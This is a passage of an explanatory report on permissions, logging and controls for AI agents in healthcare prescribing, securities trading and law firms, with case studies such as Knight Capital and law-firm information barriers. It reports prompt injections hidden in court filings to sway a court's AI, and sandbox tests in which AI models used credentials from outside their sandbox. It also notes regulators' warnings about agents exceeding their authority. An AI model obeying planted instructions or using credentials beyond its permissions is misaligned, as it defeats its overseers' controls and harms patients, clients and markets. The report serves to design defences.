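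Caps are harder to apply to prescriptions. A pound has the same value in every payment, so a bank can add up payments and compare the total with a cap. But ten milligrams is a normal dose of one drug and a dangerous dose of another, and the safe dose can change with the patient's health. A low dose can also be unsafe. If the agent pays Northside Energy too little, Ms. Shah can send the rest later, but a patient who gets too little medication may have a stroke. A prescription limit therefore needs a minimum as well as a maximum, and someone has to review both when the patient's condition changes.

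The cases also differ in who is harmed if the limits are too loose. Ms. Shah sets limits on her own money and bears much of the loss, while Dr. Lee sets the limits for a renewal and the patient suffers the harm.

Payment systems can tolerate errors that they can repair afterwards. A shop can refund a purchase, and card networks have procedures for reversing disputed charges, although a bank transfer can be hard to recover. If the refill agent makes 600 renewals a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, it makes 219 wrong renewals a year. A shop that made 219 errors on £20 purchases could refund them all for £4,380 and treat that as a cost of business. The hospital can't take back a dose that a patient has swallowed, so it has to do more of its checking before the agent acts.

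A prescription causes no harm until the patient takes the drug, so the hospital has some time to check it. The hospital could hold automatic renewals for a few hours before the pharmacy dispenses them, while it runs the interaction check and a pharmacist cancels any that look wrong. A patient who asks for a renewal a week before her tablets run out would not notice the delay.

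## Securities trading: order limits and mandatory records of algorithms

An exchange can execute an order for shares in less than a millisecond, so brokers have to check orders by machine before sending them, whereas a hospital can hold a prescription renewal for a few hours. Software has placed most share orders for years, and the rules on such software apply to both simple programs and AI agents.

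### What a FIX order contains

Brokers, fund managers and many exchanges send orders in the format of the Financial Information eXchange (FIX) protocol, which dates from 1992. A FIX message is a list of numbered fields. Suppose a brokerage in Paris manages its clients' portfolios, and its AI agent decides to buy 500 shares at no more than €20.10. A human trader then sends the order to the exchange. These are the main fields, with explanations on the right:

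```
35=D                         new order
49=BROKER1                   sender
34=1182                      message number
11=ORD-7731                  order number
55=XYZ                       share
54=1                         buy
38=500                       quantity
40=2      44=20.10           limit order, highest price
448=10442 452=3              client
448=20017 452=122 2376=22    decided by: an algorithm
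448=30655 452=12  2376=24    executed by: a person
```

European rules add the last three lines. Each contains a short code, and the broker separately tells the exchange which client, algorithm or employee the code stands for. A FHIR request for a new prescription has no such fields, so a hospital has to get the same facts from the token.

FIX also numbers every message in a session. If the exchange receives message 1182 and then 1184, it detects that 1183 is missing and requests it. A log of an agent's requests would be easier to trust if its entries were numbered the same way.

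The "decided by" field covers only people and algorithms inside the exchange's member firm. If a client's AI agent chose the shares and told the broker to buy them, the broker would leave the field blank. Thousands of small investors could therefore use the same agent, and none of their orders would record it.

### Who has to check the order

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers this access.

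The broker must have controls designed to block duplicate-looking orders and orders with an unreasonable price or size. It must also block any order that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. Suppose a customer's agent may place orders of up to $100,000 each and $1 million in total, and it sends 15 orders for $90,000 each. Every order is under the per-order limit, but the broker must refuse the twelfth because it would bring the total to $1.08 million. The total must include orders still waiting to be executed. Otherwise, all 15 could be accepted if the agent sent them before the first one was executed.

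The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. The National Law Review describes an exception in the SEC staff's guidance that lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks to a client that is itself a broker, if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. Brokers may also use risk tools from independent suppliers.

The rule exists because a customer in a hurry would like looser checks, while the broker and the rest of the market share the risk. Putting the limits in an AI agent's own software would be no safer, because an attacker may control that software. But each broker sees only the orders its customers place through it, so an agent with accounts at three brokers could have three separate million-dollar limits.

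### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

The best-documented failure of such controls involved ordinary software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

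1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.
2. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read these messages, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
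4. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, it ran Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.
5. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. They then began to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, owed about $3.15 billion of shares in other stocks, and lost more than $460 million. It also harmed other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

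The exchanges had no reason to reject most of these orders. The average execution was for about 100 shares, and the messages were valid in form. In some of them, Knight falsely marked short sales (sales of borrowed shares) as ordinary ones, but that mark was still a valid value for the field.

A limit on the account's total position would have worked much better. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the router. The account gained an average of almost $2.5 million of positions per second, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

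### Which checks would have stopped it

European rules for algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018 under the MiFID II directive, list the required checks in more detail. The technical standard RTS 6 applies to investment firms whose software decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. That definition would include most AI agents that trade.

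| Check in RTS 6 | What it blocks | Likely effect on Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders too far from the market price | Small, because prices moved gradually |
| Maximum order value and volume | Single large orders | None, because the orders were small |
| Maximum number of messages | Floods of orders | Uncertain, because the router was always busy |
| Repeated execution limit | A strategy that has run too many times | Stops it, if counted per customer order |
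| Market and credit risk limits | Too much total exposure | Stops it within seconds |

Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. The SEC also suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, a simple check that Knight lacked.

The hospital's refill agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the software that closes completed renewal requests breaks down. The agent receives the same request again, gets a new token and writes the same prescription. The drug and dose match the old prescription, so the renewal rule accepts each copy. The hospital's server should keep its own count of prescriptions and compare the total with the number of requests. It could also stop the agent after, say, 700 prescriptions in a day. Under RTS 6, a trading strategy that reaches its repeated execution limit stays off until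 a designated employee turns it back on. A hospital could have a pharmacist restart the agent.

RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. An agent that shares a login with a person would make this much harder.

Waiting for an access token to expire is too slow to replace a kill switch. At Knight's average pace, a five-minute token would have allowed another $740 million of positions. The enforcement point should be able to refuse an agent's next request even if its token is still valid. But a kill switch cannot reverse a completed trade. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have had well over $1 billion of unwanted positions.

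Someone must also have the authority to use the kill switch. Knight had no procedures for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the bug while the router kept sending orders.

### Identifying the algorithm and the time

European firms must report which person or algorithm made an investment decision and which one carried it out. The firm gives each algorithm an identifier, which must be unique to a set of program code or a trading strategy. It must use this identifier consistently and never give it to another algorithm.

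The rule predates agents that take their strategy from a written prompt. A brokerage could change its agent's prompt from "buy undervalued companies" to "follow whatever is rising" and argue that the program is the same. Giving each new prompt or language model its own code would be safer, just as the hospital should save each version of the refill agent's prompt separately.

In the United States, *Market Access Rule*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, points brokers to a requirement to register the people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms. By that logic, brokers should probably also register employees who write a trading agent's prompt, because the prompt can determine the strategy.

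Investigators also need to know the order of events at different firms. EU rules let the clocks used for high-frequency trading differ from official time by up to 100 microseconds. The limit is one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice. A US proposal from November 2026 would allow 50 milliseconds for most clocks and one second for those used only for manual orders and allocation reports, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

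If one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, their timestamps for the same moment can differ by a tenth of a second. Knight averaged about 148 executions in that time. Under the strictest European limit, the difference would be at most 200 microseconds, less than the average time between two of Knight's executions. A hospital doesn't need such precision for 600 renewals a day, but its servers should agree to within a second or so. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent read an allergy list before or after someone changed it.

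### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States collects its trading records in one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It was a response to the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when nearly $1 trillion of stock market value temporarily disappeared. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stronger financial regulation, recalls that some shares fell to $1 and others rose above $100,000, and that regulators did not understand why.

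Before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), regulators had to combine records from several systems, which was slow and prone to error. The CAT follows each order for shares or listed options across markets, from the first instruction, through any changes, to execution or cancellation. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) says that the CAT is the only source that gives regulators order-level data across markets. The SEC required it in 2012, but the exchanges did not report it complete until July 2024.

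The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was originally expected to collect 58 billion records a day. By 2025, it was collecting as many as 500 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025). The SEC estimated in 2016 that running the CAT would cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* puts the 2026 budget at about $156 million after a series of cuts. Some of the savings come from keeping less data for less time, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

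The dispute over who pays for the CAT has gone to court twice. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers. The court noted that those who govern the CAT have little reason to control costs they don't bear. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) replaced that plan in March with a similar one that lets the CAT bill brokers only until March 31, 2028. Opponents challenged the new plan, and SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported them on behalf of the securities industry.

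The SEC now wants to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that a November 20 proposal would repeal the 2012 rule, have exchanges and brokers report directly to the SEC or its designee, and fund the system with money from Congress. The public can comment until January 25, 2027. The CAT keeps running in the meantime, and firms would still have to report much the same data under the new rule.

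### What regulators have said about AI agents

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that their many steps could make a decision hard to trace. It suggested that brokers monitor what agents can access, decide where a person must be involved, track agents' actions and restrict what they can do. FINRA did not create a new format for recording an agent's decisions. Its existing supervision rules apply to brokers whatever technology they use.

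In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading systems built on similar models might all react in the same way and make a crisis worse. It also said that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, without any human intending this.

Broker-level limits only partly protect against either problem. If 50 firms' agents each sell $20 million of the same shares, every firm may be within its limits while the market absorbs $1 billion of sales. Regulators could see the pattern in combined records, but usually only afterwards. Exchanges can limit the damage by halting trading when prices move too far, and they don't need to know which agents caused the move.

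### Whether other sectors should copy these rules

The strongest part of the trading rules is that a firm other than the customer must check the customer's orders, and can be fined if its checks are inadequate. The firm's chief executive must also certify the controls every year, but this does not guarantee that they are adequate. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the reviews behind it had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

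Cost is the usual objection to copying the records, but little of it depends on how many records there are. If the CAT received 500 billion records every trading day, a cost of $250 million a year would be about $2 per million records. At that rate, storing the refill agent's 2.8 million log entries a year would cost less than $6. Most of the expense falls on the firms that have to report. SIFMA cites the SEC's 2016 estimate that brokers would spend $1.5 billion a year on reporting, about 27 times its estimate for the central system, and says that the technical instructions had reached 1,642 pages by 2022. Hospitals would face a similar burden if every vendor's system had to report to one national database.

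The other objection is surveillance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in finance. Randall reports that the head of the American Securities Association, which represents brokers, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC has partly accepted the criticism. Between 2020 and 2026, it let the exchanges first stop collecting and later delete social security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. Regulators who need a name must now request it from brokers through an older system. Storing names separately is a sensible design for any shared log of agents' actions, although a long enough series of trades or prescriptions may still identify someone.

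Like a FHIR AuditEvent, the European algorithm code and the American database don't show why an agent acted. Suppose an agent places 50 large orders to sell, cancels each within a second, and then buys at the lower price. This looks like spoofing, an illegal way of moving prices with orders the trader plans to cancel. The records would show every order and cancellation and, in Europe, the algorithm's code. But the agent might instead have been reacting to news that changed from second to second. Only the firm's own record of the agent's prompts and output might show which it was. European regulators can ask a firm to describe an algorithm's strategy and limits, but that description may not explain one morning's orders.

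Hospitals and other data holders would do best to copy the checks and the algorithm codes, but leave the records with each organisation rather than in one central database. The case for a central database is strongest in trading, where a single event can involve dozens of firms within a second and no firm can see all of it. A faulty prescription renewal usually involves one hospital and a pharmacy, and an investigator can ask both for their logs.

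## Law: court filing formats, matter-level access and records of document use

Brokers must check a customer's order before it reaches an exchange, but law has no comparable checkpoint for most of an AI agent's work. A court sees only the documents filed with it, and each law firm sets its own rules for what the agent reads before filing.

### What the legal standards cover

Most legal data standards only describe content.

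| Standard | What it describes | Permissions | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Court Filing | Messages that carry documents to a court | Codes for sensitive documents, but no rules on users' access | Filing number, status, hash of the document |
| Akoma Ntoso | The parts of statutes, bills and judgments | None | A document's versions, not its readers |
| LEDES | Law firms' invoices | None | Billed work, not the documents behind it |
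| SALI | Codes for areas of law and kinds of legal work | None | None |

A firm could still use data from the last three in its own rules. For example, a firm with SALI codes on its files could keep an agent out of all criminal cases, but it would have to write and enforce that rule itself.

### How a document reaches the court

Suppose Ms. Ortega, a partner at an invented law firm, has an AI agent prepare a motion for her client Alder Foods. In a court that follows OASIS's *Electronic Court Filing Version 5.01* (2023), the motion goes through these steps:

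1. The firm's filing software gets the court's policy, which lists such things as the maximum file size and whether the court accepts sealed documents.
2. The software sends the motion with a message that identifies the case and the party it is for.
3. The court's system replies with a filing number, which later messages about the filing repeat.
4. A clerk reviews the motion, or the court's software accepts it automatically. A rejection must come with an explanation.
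5. The court enters the motion in its official record.
6. The court's system reports the result, with a hash of the motion as it now stands in the record.

Ms. Ortega can compare that hash with the hash of the file she approved. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, though, because a clerk's stamp also changes the file. The standard recommends that courts keep the complete original messages as evidence, which would settle the question.

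The standard defines a filer as a lawyer, a judicial official or a person without a lawyer, but does not specify how the court should verify who is filing. In OASIS's *Request for assistance from ECF TC*, an August 2022 email, the committee's chair wrote that the committee had intentionally left this to implementers, and he asked OASIS's security specialists for help. The version published a year later still only recommends that the sending system prove its identity.

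US federal courts use a separate system called CM/ECF. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*, normally requires people with lawyers to file electronically. People without lawyers may do so only if a court order or local rule allows it. A filing made through a person's account counts as signed by her if she authorised it and her name is in the signature block.

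The receipt is a Notice of Electronic Filing, which the system emails to the registered filers in the case. The time on the notice is the official time of filing under the *Administrative Procedures for Electronic Filing* (2022) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The notice also includes a link that lets the recipient view the document free only once. An agent that sorts Ms. Ortega's email could use up that free view, so it should save a copy when it opens the link.

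### Who answers for what the agent files

An agent can draft the motion and fill in the filing message without a court login. It needs one only to submit the filing.

Federal courts already have a type of account that resembles a delegated token. *Using Filing Agents* (2021), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Oregon, describes "filing agents", employees who file for a lawyer under their own logins. They can't have more permissions than the lawyer, and she decides whether they may pay fees for her. The public sees only her name, but she can look up each filing agent's transactions in her log. Lawyers no longer need to share their passwords with employees who have these accounts, according to *Filing Agents*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Mexico.

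If an AI agent had its own filing account, its filings would be easy to tell apart from those of Ms. Ortega's staff. But the courts created these accounts for people, so the firm should ask the court before registering software. The account may also give the agent too much access. *NextGen Filing Agents*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Texas, describes a filing agent as having the same permissions as the lawyer. An agent that Ms. Ortega set up for one motion could therefore file in her other cases in that court.

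Lending the agent Ms. Ortega's own login is worse. *Local Rule 5-1* of the federal court for Northern California lets a lawyer authorise "another person" to file with her login, but she remains fully responsible for the document. It is unclear whether "person" could include software. For now, the agent should prepare the filing and Ms. Ortega should submit it.

Under federal Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, among other things, that its factual claims have evidentiary support. Florida Justice's *FRCP 11 Sanctions* notes that a court can penalise violations. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since June 1, applies the same principle to AI. Judges may adopt its model rule, under which the signer certifies that she has reviewed the paper and that it contains no invented cases.

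The New York order also states that lawyers should not have to disclose their use of AI, because their duties are the same whether or not they use it. A filing there therefore needs no equivalent of HL7's `AIAST` label, and the firm's records may be the only evidence of what the agent wrote. By contrast, the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require disclosure when a party files AI-generated material *ex parte*, meaning without the usual notice to the other side. Lakewood Municipal Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* bans the use of AI to prepare filings, except for search engines.

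Court systems can't do much of the checking for Ms. Ortega. The filing message contains data about the motion but not its arguments, so the court's software can reject an oversized file but not a false citation. Federal clerks may not refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong. The firm should therefore run its own checks before Ms. Ortega reads the final version. Software can look up every citation in a case database and search for full social security numbers, which federal rules require filers to shorten to the last four digits.

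Litigants can also use filings to attack a court's AI. *Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a Connecticut judge found hidden instructions in a litigant's filings. At least one was meant to influence how an AI reviewing the case would rule. The judge withdrew the litigant's right to file electronically. A court that automates step 4 should keep its AI from accepting or rejecting anything by itself, because a check of the message's data fields would miss instructions in the document's text.

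### Access by matter and information barriers

Law firms control documents mainly through a document management system, which stores contracts, drafts and emails by matter. A matter is one piece of work for one client, such as a lawsuit or the purchase of a company. The firm can open a matter to all its lawyers or only to the team working on it.

An information barrier, also called an ethical wall, keeps particular people out of a matter even if their other permissions would let them in. Firms use barriers because one lawyer's conflict of interest can disqualify the whole firm. When a lawyer joins from a firm that represented the other side, many US states let her new firm keep the case if it screens her from it. The firm may later have to prove that the screen worked, so it needs a record of who opened the files.

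### An agent with a partner's access

Suppose the firm has 5,000 matters with about 400 documents each, and Ms. Ortega can open 1,200 of the matters. These include Alder's purchase of a bottling plant and an earlier deal between the same seller and Birch Drinks, a competitor of Alder. She supervises both teams with the clients' consent. The firm has barred Mr. Chen, an associate on the Alder team, from Birch's matter.

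Ms. Ortega asks the agent what limit on liability the seller might accept. What happens next depends on the agent's access.

| | Access to the Alder matter only | Ms. Ortega's access |
|---|---|---|
| Documents within reach | 400 | 480,000 |
| What the agent finds | The seller's first draft | The draft, and the 15% limit in Birch's confidential contract |
| What it writes | A memo based on the draft | A memo that recommends asking for 15% |

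The agent saves the second memo in the Alder matter, and Mr. Chen reads it. Every access check passed because Ms. Ortega may open Birch's contract and Mr. Chen may open Alder's memo. But Birch's confidential terms have crossed the barrier and may help its competitor. Without an agent, Ms. Ortega could have made the same mistake, but she probably would have noticed whose contract she was reading.

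To prevent this, the firm should allow the agent only documents that both Ms. Ortega and the Alder team may open. A gateway between the agent and the document system could look up each document's matter and block any document that they may not both open. It would have to filter search results too, because a title or a short extract can reveal a deal.

Lawyers have good reasons to search across matters, mainly to reuse wording. The firm could build a separate library of contracts with the clients' details removed and let every agent search that. If it allows wider searches, it needs a rule that nobody may open the agent's memo unless they may also open every document the agent read to write it. That rule would have blocked Mr. Chen. The rule depends on a complete list of sources, which should come from the gateway, not the model.

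### What the document systems log

Two widely used document systems, iManage and NetDocuments, opened to outside agents through MCP in May 2026. LawNext's *iManage MCP Server Is Now Available to Connect Governed Knowledge* (2026) covers the iManage release. Cameron's *iManage unveils open protocol* (2026) reports that NetDocuments announced a similar connection with Anthropic on May 12.

In both, the agent works with the user's own permissions. This keeps existing barriers in place, so an agent working for Mr. Chen can't open Birch's files. The same rule gives Ms. Ortega's agent the wide access in the example. A customer quoted by NetDocuments presents this access as the main benefit, because the AI can work from everything his firm's lawyers are already allowed to open.

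NetDocuments' *AI & MCP Integrations* describes a narrower standard tier, in which users pick the documents to share, and a premium tier, in which agents search by themselves. The standard tier would have suited Alder's purchase better, though Ms. Ortega would have had to find the documents first.

The promises about logging are broader than the details. iManage's *Model Context Protocol* states that the company "logs every interaction". Its help page, iManage's *Data security and privacy*, shows which actions appear in a document's history:

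| Agent's action | Entry in the document's history |
|---|---|
| Opens a document | Yes, as "Viewed" with the version number |
| Uploads or moves a document | Yes |
| Searches without opening a document | None listed |
| Works on a folder or workspace | No |
| Uses the Tracker or Insight+ tools | No |

An entry for a viewed document gives the user, the time and the channel, "iManage MCP Service". The listed details don't include which AI program made the request, so if Ms. Ortega uses two agents, the firm can't tell from the entry which one opened Birch's contract. Administrators can't see her MCP sessions on the session page either, because iManage designed that page as a personal security tool, but they can turn MCP access on or off for each user.

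Custom AI programs can also register themselves with iManage's server without an administrator setting them up. A firm should find out whether it can block programs it hasn't approved. It should also recheck the tools from time to time, because Anthropic warns users of Claude's connectors that it can't verify that a developer's tools won't change.

Thomson Reuters' *Supported tools* lists two sets of tools for HighQ, a platform that law firms use to share files with clients. Users get 16 read-only tools that work across every site they can open, and administrators get separate audit tools. An agent with only the user tools can't change any files, but it could still include one client's information in an answer for another.

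When an agent uses a document stored in NetDocuments, the text goes to the agent's model, wherever that runs, although NetDocuments states that documents never leave its platform. iManage is more careful, and advises customers in a brief to ask their AI vendors what data leaves the system.

### Chain of custody in discovery

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. For electronic files, a specialist usually copies the originals, calculates a hash of each copy and logs every transfer. Since 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) has let a qualified person certify in writing that a copy is authentic instead of testifying in court. That person typically checks that the copy's hash matches the original's.

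An agent that reviews these files should work on a second, read-only copy, because saving a file can change its contents or dates. For each document, the firm should record the hash, the versions of the model and prompt, the agent's decision and any change a lawyer made. If the other side challenges the review, the firm can then rerun part of it.

Matching hashes don't show that the agent chose the right files. If 10,000 of the documents are confidential legal advice and the agent misses 0.5% of them, the firm would give 50 to the other side, and their hashes would still match. Before the exchange begins, the firm should ask the judge for an order under Rule 502(d), which can provide that such a disclosure doesn't waive the client's right to keep the advice secret.

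### Whether the other side can demand the agent's logs

Discovery covers electronic records, including an agent's logs. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. An organisation that expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting relevant records. If a patient sued the hospital over a diazepam renewal, her lawyers could ask for the refill agent's prompts, and the hospital could no longer delete them to protect privacy.

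Attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine can keep such records from the opposing party. The privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client made to get or give legal advice. The doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in February that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied to a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, the service's terms did not keep the exchanges confidential, and no lawyer had told Heppner to use it. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that the FBI had seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and that neither the judge nor the parties had found an earlier case on the question. The judge left room for a different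 result if a lawyer had directed the use of Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* highlights his remark that Claude might then arguably have acted like a trained professional.

Other courts have protected AI records. Federal courts in Michigan and Colorado held that plaintiffs without lawyers did not lose work product protection by using AI tools, according to the Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. The decisions may be compatible, since those plaintiffs were acting as their own lawyers, but no appeals court has settled the matter in these cases.

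The claim to privilege is stronger for Ms. Ortega's agent than for Heppner's chats because a lawyer directs the agent. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) advises firms to document that direction and to sign contracts that forbid training on their data. A token that names both Ms. Ortega and the agent would be useful evidence of the lawyer's direction. Paying for a business product may not be enough, since Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* warns that the terms of several give no more legal protection than the consumer versions.

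Protection may also vary within one log. Ms. Ortega's prompts reveal her thinking about the case, while an entry showing that someone opened a contract at 2:14 is mostly factual. But a list of the documents her agent opened could show which ones she considers important. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), a federal appeals court protected a lawyer's selection of documents for this reason, though later courts have read the decision narrowly. The firm should store prompts separately from access entries. It could then prove that an information barrier held by handing over only the entries.

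### Whether law needs a common permission standard

None of the four legal standards can express a permission such as "read documents in the Alder matter until Friday". A firm can set a similar permission in its document system, but it has to set it again in its billing, research and filing software. This gap will matter more as these products become connected. In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced plans to link three of its products, including HighQ, to iManage through MCP.

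Client confidentiality is a good reason to keep each firm's records apart. Even the name of a matter can be secret, since a name like "Alder: purchase of bottling plant" could move a share price if it leaked. Law firms also have less need than hospitals to exchange records, because a client's file mostly stays with one firm.

A common format for permissions doesn't require anyone to share records. A SMART scope has the same form at every hospital and contains nothing about the patient's illness. A legal version could identify the matter by a random number that only the firm could match to a client. It could also list the permitted operations, an expiry date and whether the output may be used outside the matter.

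Confidentiality is a reason to adopt such a format. Clients often send their law firms written instructions on how to handle their documents, and some now restrict the use of AI. A firm with 500 clients may have 500 sets of instructions in prose, which its software can't enforce. If Birch had been able to express "no AI agent may use our documents for another client" in a standard form, the document system could have kept Birch's contract out of Ms. Ortega's search.

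Nobody currently has to build this, whereas certified US health record systems have to support SMART. Courts and bar regulators mostly hold the individual lawyer responsible. That works for a motion, which she can read before signing, but she can't review a search of 480,000 documents in the same way. Large corporate clients may be the most likely source of pressure, because they can make a permission format a condition of hiring the firm.

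## Agents that work outside the structured interfaces

A permission limits an agent only if the agent's requests pass through software that checks the permission. US certification does not require record vendors to let outside programs create prescriptions through FHIR. Suppose the hospital's vendor doesn't allow it. The refill agent can still make its 12 reads for each renewal, but not its one write, so the pharmacy manager installs a computer-use agent on an office computer and signs it in as Dr. Lee.

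This agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at a specific position or text to type. The software carries out the action and takes another screenshot. In this way the agent opens the chart, finds the old prescription, and clicks "reorder" and then "sign", as Dr. Lee would.

The record system still enforces Dr. Lee's own permissions, shows its usual warnings about allergies and interactions, and logs each chart under her name. But the agent presents no token, so its five scopes no longer apply. The renewal rule doesn't apply either, because the hospital exempted Dr. Lee's own prescriptions from it. The agent could prescribe ten times the usual dose of an opioid, and the system would log the prescription as Dr. Lee's. It would also lack the `AIAST` label, since the server adds that only to records that arrive with the agent's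 token.

### Six routes around the interface

Agents can also bypass the standard interface without using a screen. In one case, the request goes through FHIR, but the rules don't cover the important content.

| Route | Control lost | Log entry lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens, with a staff login | Scopes and the renewal rule | The agent's name | The staff member's permissions, on-screen warnings, a log under her name |
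| A patient's or customer's own login | Limits on kinds of data and actions | The agent's name | Access to one person's records only |
| Exports and data warehouses | Consent checks, limits on the number of patients | An entry for each record read | The warehouse's own permissions and query log |
| Notes and attachments | Rules about single facts or doses | Which facts the agent read or wrote | Permission for the whole document, an entry for opening it |
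| Email and meeting tools | Most limits on data and recipients | Any link to a patient's record | The mail server's log, attendance lists |
| Credentials left within reach | The agent's own limits | The agent's name | The limits and expiry date of the credential |

The patient who takes blood pressure tablets might give her own AI agent her password for the hospital's website. The site shows only her chart, so the agent can't expose anyone else's. But it can message her doctors and cancel her appointments, even if she only wanted it to read test results. The hospital can't tell from its log whether she or the agent cancelled an appointment.

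Many hospitals copy their records every night into a data warehouse, which they use for reports and research. An agent that answers managers' questions from the warehouse sends no FHIR requests, so the FHIR server's log may have one entry for the export of 400,000 charts and none for the charts the agent then read. The warehouse can log queries and hide columns from some accounts, but staff have to set up those controls separately. If the export drops labels such as `ETH`, which marks substance-use records, the warehouse has no simple way to withhold those records. If a patient withdraws her consent, her records stay in the warehouse at least until the next export.

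The server can still control whether an agent may open or create a note, and it logs the action, but it can't control what the note contains. An agent with permission to write notes could write "increase to 10 mg", and a nurse might act on it. A dose limit wouldn't prevent this because there would be no MedicationRequest to check.

Meeting tools can spread patient information without opening a chart. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case in Ontario, Canada, in which a meeting agent made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. A FHIR log could not have shown any of this, but investigators at least had a list of recipients from the invitation.

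Developers also leave passwords and keys in settings files, shared folders and old scripts. An agent that finds one may use it to finish a task that its own token doesn't allow, and the action is then logged under the key owner's name. In November 2026, Anthropic published test results on this behaviour, which Help Net Security summarises in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic ran the tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine a program. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

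These rates don't predict how often an agent would do the same in a hospital, where the tasks and available credentials are different. But the rate for one model was more than twelve times the rate for another, so a hospital that replaces its agent's model could greatly change this risk without changing any permissions. Removing stray credentials and making the remaining ones short-lived is safer than relying on the model not to use them.

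### How common unapproved agents are

In a survey for Imprivata, which sells digital security to hospitals, 72% of 250 health industry leaders responsible for security and AI strategy said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. According to Bettelheim, 28% of health organisations had AI agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

Imprivata benefits from an alarming result. The 72% is also a share of officials, not of agents, so an official at a hospital with one unapproved transcription tool could have given the same answer as an official at a hospital with 50 agents signed in as doctors. The question combined tools with agents, so the survey doesn't show how many of these programs could change a record. The survey is good evidence that hospitals' lists of approved agents are incomplete, but weak evidence of how much unapproved agents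 do.
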